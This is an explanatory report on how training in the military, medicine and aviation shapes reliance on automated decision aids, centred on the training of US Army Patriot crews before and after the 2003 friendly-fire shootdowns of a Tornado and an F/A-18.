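# How professional training shapes reliance on AI and automated decision aids in the military, medicine and aviation

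## What it means to rely on a decision aid, and how training can change it

Soldiers, doctors and pilots all work with decision aids, which are systems that give a person a warning, a classification, a diagnosis or a recommended action. Some use machine learning, and others run on fixed rules that engineers wrote decades ago. The professions teach different ways of treating the output. Airline pilots learn to immediately obey a resolution advisory, which is a cockpit instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed to avoid a collision. Radiologists whose software marks a possible bleed on a head scan learn to read the scan and check the mark.

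Whether either lesson is good depends mostly on how often the aid is right and how well the person can tell when it is wrong.

### The vocabulary and where it came from

Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Parasuraman and Riley described much the same pair in 1997 as the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. They traced much of the disuse to false alarms. If designers ignore how rare a danger is when they set a warning's threshold, most warnings will be false and operators will stop heeding them. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues brought both misuse and disuse into research for the US Army in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001).

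Automation bias is the tendency to accept an aid's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier developed the idea in the 1990s, in research for NASA on cockpit-like tasks. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error in *Automation*, the final report on part of that work. A person makes a commission error by following the aid's wrong advice, and an omission error by failing to act because the aid gave no warning. Both count as overreliance, since the absence of a warning is in effect advice that nothing is wrong.

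Complacency is a related problem in which people check an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. It matters most in supervisory control, where the machine acts and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears in both experts and novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

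Trust is separate from all of these terms because it is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. The review *Trust in automation* (2004) argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. But trust and reliance don't always match. Participants in one of Skitka's experiments guessed that their aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives.

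Good training aims for calibrated reliance, which means relying on the aid according to how accurate it is in each case. AI researchers usually call this appropriate reliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Calibration training is meant to produce this kind of reliance rather than general trust or general doubt. The experimental literature is a weak guide to how professionals respond, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

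### The arithmetic of following and overriding

Let p be the aid's accuracy, f the share of right advice that the person wrongly rejects, and c the share of wrong advice that the person corrects. The accuracy of person and aid together is then:

joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The first term counts right advice that the person accepted, and the second counts wrong advice that the person corrected. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the same accounting for two-way decisions such as bleed or no bleed. The formula assumes that rejecting right advice yields a wrong answer, which is always true in a two-way decision. Where several answers are acceptable, the formula can count an acceptable override as an error. A doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one has corrected nothing, so c counts only overrides of wrong advice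 that produce a right answer.

If an aid is right 95% of the time, someone who always obeys it has an accuracy of 0.95. Suppose a course teaches people to catch half of the aid's errors (c = 0.5) but also leads them to reject 5% of its good advice (f = 0.05). Joint accuracy is then 0.9025 + 0.025 = 0.9275, which is worse than always obeying the aid. If they reject only 1% of the good advice, joint accuracy is 0.9405 + 0.025 = 0.9655, so the human check improves on the aid alone.

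Suppose an aid gets 1,900 of 2,000 decisions right. A user who catches half of its 100 errors corrects 50 decisions, but if they also reject 5% of its correct advice, they get 95 other decisions wrong.

Checking beats always obeying when it corrects more decisions than it spoils, that is, when (1 − p)c > pf, or c > f·p/(1 − p). The required ratio of c to f rises steeply as the aid improves. At p = 0.95, the person must be more than 19 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

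| Aid's accuracy (p) | Break-even condition | Most good advice a person can reject and still break even, if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | c > 2.3f | 21% |
| 0.88 | c > 7.3f | 6.8% |
| 0.95 | c > 19f | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | c > 99f | 0.5% |

A habit of overriding an aid can make sense when the aid is 70% accurate but do harm after it is upgraded, even though the person's judgement has not got worse.

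This is also why general doubt can do harm. Suppose a lecture on how AI can fail leads its audience to reject one recommendation in ten, without making them any better at telling which ones are wrong. Then f and c both equal 0.1, and joint accuracy with the 95% aid falls to 0.86.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but in practice they rarely are. If following wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the condition becomes kc > f·p/(1 − p). With k = 10, the course that failed above, with f at 5%, has a clear net benefit. An air-defence unit that especially fears friendly fire (an attack on one's own or allied forces) might reasonably accept many needless hesitations, while a unit that expects a missile attack might not.

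Skitka's first experiment provides values for f and c. Eighty students did a computer task modelled on flying, in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and reported waypoints on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was right on 88, missed six that needed a response, and was wrong on the other six. The aided students acted correctly on an average of 83.03 of the 88 good prompts, so f was about 0.056. They got 5.64 of the other 12 events right, so c was about 0.47. With p = 0.88, c had to exceed about 0.41 for them to do better than a hypothetical student who always followed the aid. They did slightly better, scoring 88.67 to that student's 88. The students without an aid scored 83.68.

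So the aid helped the students a good deal, and the students added almost nothing to the aid. (Some of that f was surely inattention and not distrust, since students without the aid handled only 71.85 of the same 88 events.)

People can also rely too little on an aid. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with about 41,000 judgements, including some by dermatologists and by doctors looking for lesions in colonoscopies. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. On those averages, in every 100 decisions people wrongly rejected the AI's answer about 14 times and rightly rejected it about 10 times.

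The order of events probably partly explains why Skitka's students followed so much bad advice while Berger's participants resisted so much good advice. In several of the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and a person who has committed to an answer tends to defend it. Skitka's students were busy with a joystick when the prompt arrived. A warning against overreliance might have helped the students but led many of Berger's participants to do worse.

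Berger and colleagues separate two things that a course might change, which are discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice whatever its quality. A shift in the leaning moves f and c together, and only better discrimination raises c without raising f. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an experiment that varied the role of the AI and not the training of the user, an AI cast as devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly.

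### Four routes from a curriculum to reliance

Training shapes reliance most visibly through the rules a curriculum states. In the armed forces, these usually come from doctrine, the organisation's official guidance on how to use a system. A rule like "obey at once" sets f close to zero at the expense of c. A rule like "always verify" is meant to raise c, but it may not change behaviour much. Skitka tested one on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the same flight task and received six wrong directives from the aid. Students told that they *could* verify directives followed 3.84 of the six on average, and those told that they *must* verify followed 3.31, a difference too small to separate from chance. A third group, which was also taught what commission and omission errors are and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. No version of the instructions reduced omission errors. Skitka counted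 only responses to the aid's mistakes, so it is unknown whether the third group also began to reject good directives. Parasuraman and Manzey later concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is compatible with a partial reduction like this one.

Someone who has only seen an aid succeed doesn't know what its mistakes look like. Failure exposure is training meant to fix this by having learners encounter the aid's real or staged errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported Skitka's view that pointing out potential errors during training was the most immediate remedy available. AI literacy training addresses the same problem by explaining how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check their output. Experience without teaching can mislead users. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation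 Bias*, cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried a baseline of trust over to other systems, which might be less capable.

A curriculum also builds unaided skill or lets it fade. To correct wrong advice, a person generally has to know the right answer, so skill at the underlying task limits c. Berger and colleagues found that people who did better without AI also did better with it. Aviation Today similarly argued that pilots who switch off the computer to stay in practice probably monitor it better the rest of the time, though it offered this as common sense, not as a finding. Skill is not enough by itself. On the six events where Skitka's aid gave no prompt, students without an aid missed 0.18 on average and students with one missed 2.44, although both groups had practised the same task. The aided group still caught more than half of these events,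 but it was watching the instruments less closely.

Examinations can also reward the wrong kind of reliance. If a test scores only the final answer, and the aid is right on 95% of the test cases, a candidate can pass by copying the aid. Loading the test with the aid's mistakes lets a candidate pass by rejecting everything instead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes the general point about team accuracy, which can rise because people accept more correct advice or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and the total does not show which. An examination of calibrated reliance needs right and wrong advice in realistic proportions, with separate marks for each. This is difficult in practice because a 40-case test with a 95% accurate aid contains only two errors, too few to show much about one candidate.

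### How the three professions train

After earning the basic licences, an airline pilot must train for a type rating, a separate qualification for a particular aircraft model or family. The pilot then returns to the simulator for regular checks, typically once or twice a year. In the simulator, instructors can stage a failure or a collision warning that the pilot may never meet in service. The checks also give the airline a regular chance to correct or reinforce the pilot's habits.

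Doctors qualify in a field of medicine. They complete medical school and several years of supervised specialty training, with licensing and specialist examinations along the way, followed by continuing education and, in some countries, periodic reassessment. A radiologist does not generally have to requalify when the hospital installs a new image-reading aid or the vendor updates it. Regulation has begun to address this gap. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that such oversight exists only where an organisation designates and trains people for the role. One of their examples is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a single patient.

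Military operators usually learn a system at a service school and then join a unit, where they drill as a crew. The unit certifies the crew on that system and repeats the process as people rotate out. Real engagements are rare, so operators get most of their experience of the aid from exercises their own organisation designs, and the scenarios largely determine which of the aid's failures a crew ever sees. According to Kahn and colleagues, choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organisation. They compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The Army's approach relied more on the machine, while the Navy's relied more on the human operator.

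## US Army Patriot crews before 2003: trained to trust the system

Patriot is the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two operators watch the radar picture. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets that the system had misclassified as enemy missiles, killing three airmen. Investigators blamed failed equipment, poor communications and overly broad software settings, as well as Army training that had taught crews to trust the system.

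### From radar track to launch

Patriot's computer keeps a running record, called a track, of each object in the sky and uses the object's height, speed and path to classify it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on a radar's signal). Patriot also sends a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry into one of the shootdowns, lists the lack of an IFF response among the signs that Patriot uses to identify a hostile missile. A friendly jet whose IFF has failed can therefore appear on the crew's screen as a missile if it flies like one.

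Crews choose separately how Patriot labels tracks and how it fires. Kahn and colleagues explain that operators can label each track as friend, unknown or hostile themselves, or let the computer do it. In semi-automatic firing mode, Patriot ranks the threats, but an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

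The difference between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes matters most when a distracted or undecided crew does nothing, because only the automatic mode will then launch a missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) criticises the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement once it was under way. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, and much of the public evidence about how its crews trained comes from his reports.

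### How automatic mode became the default

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to engage, the computer ran most of the battle. There would have been few friendly aircraft at that height and little time for anyone to deliberate. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, where friendly and hostile aircraft could share the same airspace.

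Some in the Army still wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to fight. The development studies that Hawley worked on gave reason not to make it the norm, at least against aircraft, because its logic was "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it gave units guidance not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because the logic was already available and might be useful in a Cold War mass attack.

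During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic. The Army had upgraded the system to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and engagements with Iraq's Scuds were too fast and complicated for an operator to control step by step. The Army was very pleased with the results. President George H. W. Bush told employees of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, that it had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. But a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that it had downed no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

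Even the higher figure would have been weak grounds for trusting Patriot around friendly aircraft. Hitting Scuds shows that the system can recognise and intercept a missile, but not that it can avoid mistaking a jet for one. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in 1991 in which automatic mode misclassified or misidentified tracks.

In 1992, while working at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school, Hawley became convinced that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged caution to the people who developed the system and its training but did not persuade them, and he made his case in an unpublished paper on research into people and automation. More than a decade later, a senior warrant officer who had helped investigate the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

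Hawley himself is the source for this account of his warning. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) was published under the same title as the 1992 draft, but it discusses the 2003 war, so it cannot show what the draft predicted. It mainly argues that automation turns operators into supervisors, who then tend to lose track of the situation and let their skills decay.

By the late 1990s the US Army was less worried about a massive Soviet air attack. Its field manual for Patriot commanders and staff, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), calls ballistic missiles "perhaps the most alarming air threat" in regional wars, although Patriot units still had to defend against aircraft. Kahn and colleagues report that the May 2002 edition made automatic engagement the default. The manual justified this partly by how little time a crew has to act on a ballistic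 missile.

That is a good reason to automate the response to a real ballistic missile, but it doesn't help determine whether the track is one. The Army had not fixed the faults that made identification uncertain.

### What the crews learned

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant in a job that he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory's staff spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, summarised the results. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

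Hawley wrote that Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The British board of inquiry also found that training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that operators had learned to trust the software. Only Hawley adds "without question", so it is safer to treat that phrase as his judgement of the culture than as something instructors told crews.

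The Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up and pack their equipment, by repeating a fixed routine until they could do it well. According to Hawley, training before 2003 concentrated on getting crews certified to join their unit's operational rotation, which they earned by executing the drills correctly. A crew could pass without ever having to work out that the computer was wrong. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

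After 1991 the Army also shortened the training of operators and crews and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. It routinely put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the battery's control station and at battalion level. It did this even though, in Hawley's view, automation had made the job harder, because a supervisor needs to understand what the machine is doing well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

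The most serious gap was that crews did not know Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. A series of operational tests had revealed the problem, and developers looked for technical fixes but did not fully solve it. Hawley found that the information never reached operator training, tactics or unit procedures. Users went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army meanwhile assumed that operators would correct for these errors, but never tested whether they could.

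So the training had no failure exposure on the point that mattered most, and it gave crews little chance of correcting wrong advice.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In 2003 Patriot's mission was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board notes that the system had no assigned role against aircraft, although batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply, and the crew fired. The Patriot missile killed both men aboard the Tornado,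 Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says it had less than ten seconds, though the figures may measure different intervals. The difference matters because the British board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held its fire while the flight path changed. That might have happened within a minute, but probably not within ten seconds.

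Commanders responded by leaving batteries in automatic mode but having them put their launchers on standby, an improvised safeguard that kept Patriot from firing until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. In his last email home, he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003). Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile to their command centre. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to radar interference. The tactical director, who ran the engagement at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Two interceptors flew towards the false target, and their own seekers found White's jet.

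Hawley believes that the tactical director only wanted to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the order would cause a launch. In that case, the launch itself was an accident caused by confusion about the mode. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes US Central Command's investigators as finding that the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that the staff meant to fire and made a straightforward commission error.

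US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of these as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The other two, 18% of the total, were the Tornado and the F/A-18. (The board counts three friendly-fire incidents because an American aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery, which it took for an enemy one.)

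Patriot made two fatal misclassifications while coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties, or only about one per 20,000 flights. Those two errors were nearly a fifth of its engagements because there were only nine real missiles to engage. If Iraq had fired 500 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, they would have been 0.4% of engagements. The Defense Science Board similarly called the largely automatic way of operating a poor match for this war, but said that heavy missile attacks would require it.

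The true number of misclassifications was probably higher. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that a journalist who had been embedded with a Patriot battery found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The public record does not show how many times crews correctly held their fire in such cases.

On the 11 engagements alone, Patriot's accuracy p was 9/11, or about 0.82. At that level, crews do better by checking than by always obeying if they are more than 4.5 times as likely to reject a false missile as a real one. But commanders feared chemical warheads, and one landing on troops could have killed far more than three people. The Army therefore had good reason to want crews to fire quickly, but much less reason to leave them unable to recognise a doubtful track.

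### Was training the cause?

Most of the rival explanations are about why Patriot was wrong, and they are strong. The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors in the Tornado's case, and counts firing doctrine and crew training together as one of them. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use around the world, but the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. A reply to Patriot's encrypted challenge would have prevented the misclassification.

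US Central Command attributed the misidentification to this IFF failure and found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board said the encrypted IFF system had already performed poorly in many exercises and that nobody had shown the resolve to fix it.

Explanations for the false track on 2 April are less settled. The physicist Theodore Postol told MIT Technology Review that batteries close together might have picked up each other's radar signals and produced false targets. He also thought that something was wrong with the interceptors' homing, since they had changed course sharply to reach the jets. If interference caused the false track, the two batteries' reports may have looked like independent confirmation when they had a common cause. The defence analyst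 John Pike said the Army had never trained with so many Patriot batteries so close together, so even the interference explanation is partly about training.

Poor communications, rather than any of these faults, partly explain why the crews accepted the wrong classification. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the unencrypted IFF codes that all coalition aircraft were using, and the British board suspected that the poor connection was one reason. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that this left the battery with only one way to identify the aircraft, which then failed. Even crews taught to doubt the system would have had little to check its classification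 against. They could have waited, but that would have been hard to do while believing that a missile was heading for their own radar.

Even so, the best evidence that training mattered is the British board's view that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The crew had learned to fire early, and its training had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. If the crew had known that a descending jet could look like an anti-radiation missile, it would at least have had a reason to wait.

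How much weight this deserves depends on which mode the battery was in, and accounts conflict. Hawley treats both shootdowns as consequences of the move to automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents and that a person confirmed the engagement. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, which fits Kahn and colleagues' account better. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", but in the British summary "autonomous" means that the battery was operating apart from its battalion, not that it was firing by itself.

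If a person did authorise the launch, the lack of decision points in automatic mode cannot explain the loss of the Tornado, because the crew had a decision point and used it to agree with the computer. This is what Hawley means when he calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

The firing mode explains more about the F/A-18 shootdown. Keeping the launchers on standby was the batteries' only barrier against an automatic launch, and a routine-sounding order removed it. Better training could also have helped, but it would have had to teach how launcher status and firing mode interact. General scepticism about the computer might not have been enough. The Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had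 done what the Army had trained them to do.

In the laboratory's explanation, designers first automated functions without working out what would be left for the operators, and training and staffing then made the problem worse. Hawley doesn't claim that training was the root cause. The Defense Science Board also called for changes to software, displays and training together, and cautioned that there was often too little data to identify exact causes. No Patriot crew with different training faced the same tracks, so the case against the training depends on investigators' judgement of what such a crew would have done. The Navy relied more on its operators, but an Aegis crew still shot down an airliner in 1988.

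## Patriot crews after 2003: how far retraining changed old habits

After the 2003 shootdowns, the US military quickly changed what Patriot crews could do on their own authority, but was much slower to change their training. By 2017 crews were learning that the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile, which earlier crews had not known. They still spent most of their training on drills, and errors like those of 2003 continued to appear when the Army tested new software.

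### The Patriot Vigilance project

The Army Research Laboratory called its inquiry the Patriot Vigilance project, after the "lack of vigilance" that Major General Vane saw in the crews. Its staff gave him two recommendations in October 2004. The first was to re-examine the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command, so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire. The second was to develop more effective crews, which meant reconsidering how much expertise the job required.

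Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the team deliberately chose the word "expertise" over "training." Expertise meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, which more hours of the same drills would not produce.

The Defense Science Board made similar recommendations and wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, warned that if instructors only inserted copies of the 2003 incidents, crews would learn to spot those anomalies, but the next one might look different. Operators needed to know that the computer would usually be right but not always, and to calibrate their reliance accordingly, walking "a fine line between blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust".

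In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) proposed training crews in two stages. Crews would first master routine air battles, in which things are what they appear to be, and then move on to ambiguous ones. Experts consulted for the project said the Army's entry-level crew certification, Table VIII, was really a "learners permit". On this view, the Army had been treating the end of the first stage as the end of training.

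### The 2006 software test

In 2006 the Army tested Post-Deployment Build 6, software meant to fix many of the faults that the war had exposed. It also tried a fire coordination centre at battalion level, which would take the firing decision away from the two operators in a battery's van. The centre had to give its staff a clearer picture of the air battle, fast enough for them to stop a ballistic missile.

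The test unit prepared from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. According to Hawley and Mares, it completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance goals. Hawley blamed a preoccupation with holding the events, too little attention to air battles, low standards, unsuitable teaching methods and poor feedback. The project had already reported many of these problems to the Army.

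During the test, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. These conditions included dropped tracks, tracks the system had matched wrongly, and lost network connections.

This is limited evidence of bad habits, because Hawley gives no count of the errors and the conditions he lists are technical faults that better-trained crews would still have faced. Since the crews were undertrained, the test could not cleanly separate their weaknesses from the software's. Test staff also rewrote many events to work around what the crews could not do. But the test does show that, three years after the shootdowns, the Army spent months preparing a unit for an important trial and still did not bring it up to standard.

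Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the Army's standard provided. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, reached the same conclusion about a more recent Patriot test, in a statement Hawley quoted in his Armed Forces Journal article.

### What an order or a switch could change

Army Patriot units fight under the Air Force's operational control. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation for each engagement. They launched no more missiles in that war. Hawley thought that authorisation would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came. A similar restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

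The order made the whole system less likely to fire, but it didn't make anyone better at telling a jet from a missile. Someone still had to judge each doubtful track, though that person was now in the Air Force.

The Army also added a control setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby. With Weapon Safe on, Patriot can't fire until an operator explicitly consents. This should prevent a repeat of the automatic launch on 2 April 2003, but an operator could still make a bad decision.

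An order or a switch applies to everyone on shift, including new arrivals, and stays in force when the crew leaves, while the Army has to build a trained habit again in each new crew. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley wrote that design changes also kept creating a need for more training, because new controls brought new procedures, and that this mildly surprised the team.

### What the Army added to training

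The project and the Army's air defence school demonstrated expertise-focused training with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Skilled crew members taught new lessons on stand-alone equipment, using repeated practice with feedback. Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal that the results were positive. Units could acquire the equipment afterwards, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part.

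By 2017, however, Hawley could list some real changes. The Army had accepted that the system was not always right. Unlike earlier crews, trainees were exposed to the system's failures through incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught them how to query the computer to check its classification of a track.

But similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when crews faced situations they had not trained for. This is roughly what one would expect if crews had learned to handle the particular surprises of 2003 but not surprises in general.

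Hawley helped design the reforms, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well the Army carried them out. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) provide a partial check in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. They worked for the Army Research Institute, a different Army research body from Hawley's, and its contractor. They started from Hawley's diagnosis, but they interviewed 55 trainers and leaders themselves and watched two battalions go through certification before deploying overseas.

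The observed crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day, of 20 to 45 minutes each. The evaluators were good at introducing plausible surprises. Even so, apart from deciding which task to do first, crews faced a real decision only once or twice a day.

### The 2017 trainer study

To give soldiers more practice making decisions, Graves and colleagues built a desktop program called the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer. It presents a fictional air battle over the south-eastern United States as a series of still radar pictures. At each decision point, soldiers choose or rank possible actions and then pick the factors that influenced their choice. The program scores their answers by how closely they match the consensus of four Patriot specialists.

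Twenty soldiers from a brigade at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, worked through all five modules in an average of two hours and 13 minutes. Thirteen were tactical control assistants, who sit beside the officer in charge of the van, and four were warrant officers. There was no control group, and none of the soldiers was a commissioned officer, although lieutenants had filled the senior seat in every crew the researchers observed.

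| Module | Average score | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 76% | 38% to 100% |
| Intermediate | 64% | 29% to 100% |
| Advanced 1 | 53% | 22% to 78% |
| Advanced 2 | 42% | 0% to 79% |
| Advanced 3 | 48% | 0% to 93% |

The later modules were harder and gave less feedback, so the falling scores don't mean that the soldiers got worse. The scores do suggest that soldiers qualified for real missions, as at least 11 of the 20 were, can differ widely from specialists about a complicated air battle. But the specialists weren't always right. They had disagreed among themselves before settling on an answer, and some soldiers said their answers differed because they followed their battery's procedures.

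After the session, the soldiers rated their skill in 11 areas from 0 to 7, both as it had been before the training and as it was afterward. The average rating rose in every area, and the rise was statistically significant in six, which mostly concerned setting priorities and anticipating what the enemy would do.

Countering a wrong track classification, the skill that mattered most in 2003, was not among the six areas that improved significantly. Its average rating rose from 3.72 to 4.33, which narrowly missed significance but was a larger rise than in two of the six. The results therefore don't show that the trainer worked for those six areas and failed for this one. The evidence for the six is also weak, because 11 comparisons have a good chance of producing at least one significant difference by luck, and none of the six would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple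 comparisons.

The soldiers' answers about their earlier training are more informative. Six of the 20 (30%) said it had "always" required them to analyse information to counter wrong classifications. Another eight said "often", three said "occasionally" and three said "never". For most of the other skills on the list, 45% or more said "always". So most of these soldiers had received the training that was missing before 2003, but less consistently than training in most other skills. Graves and colleagues were cautious even about this, because they had not watched the brigade's own training and the training they had watched elsewhere was mostly procedural.

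None of this shows how the soldiers would behave in a Patriot van. Graves and colleagues did not test them again later or compare them with soldiers who had not used the trainer, and they acknowledged that they could not say whether performance in operations had improved. The soldiers also gave both sets of ratings after two hours of instruction, when people naturally expect to have improved.

The study also did not measure reliance, since it did not count how many wrong classifications soldiers caught or how many right ones they rejected. None of the trainer's 15 problems is labelled as a case of the computer misclassifying a track. The trainer also put the relevant data on a single page, whereas an operator in the van has to find it through various switches and tabs. The operator has to doubt the classification before looking for that data, so someone with automation bias may never look.

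### Why the old teaching lasted

Much of a crew's job is settled before the first soldier trains on a system. The Pentagon usually writes detailed requirements, then develops, tests and fields the system. Hawley calls this an "irreversible waterfall" because by the time formal tests show whether people can supervise the machine, there is rarely time or money to redesign it. Patriot's developers had assumed that automation would remove many human errors and reduce the need for training. Both assumptions proved wrong, but by then they were part of the design.

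When tests did reveal problems with the crews, the Army could easily set them aside because it classed soldiers' performance as supporting the system, not as part of how well the system worked. Hawley reviewed about 20 years of assessments and found that the most common way to play down a human problem was to call it an isolated training issue that schools or units could fix later, though in most cases they never did.

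Nobody was required to fix the training problems that the 2006 test revealed. When a test reveals a hardware fault, the programme's manager must produce a plan to correct it before the Army will release the system, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. After the 2006 test, the evaluator decided that it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands that run the Army's schools and units. It could tell them about a training problem, but they did not have to respond. The request to release the new software mostly did not address the test's findings about training.

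The Army added the lessons that did reach its schools to existing courses, and Hawley found that it had not substantially lengthened training to make room for them. The basic course for Patriot operators lasts 20 weeks and has to cover maintenance, communications and setting up the equipment as well as air battles. New officers get even less training on Patriot, since it takes up only a fraction of a shorter course and most of them go on to other units. The lieutenants who run Patriot crews may therefore have had less schooling on the system than their soldiers.

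Examinations then rewarded the old habits. A battery needs at least two certified crews to count as ready, so its commander has a strong reason to get crews to pass. Graves and colleagues saw that when a crew did badly, evaluators reran the same scenario or a close variation, and the crew tended to repeat the procedure it had used before. "The end goal was doing it right, not necessarily understanding why it was right," they wrote. Hawley and Mares estimated that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses, because trainees start to recognise it. A crew can therefore pass by remembering the scenario, without getting better at questioning the computer.

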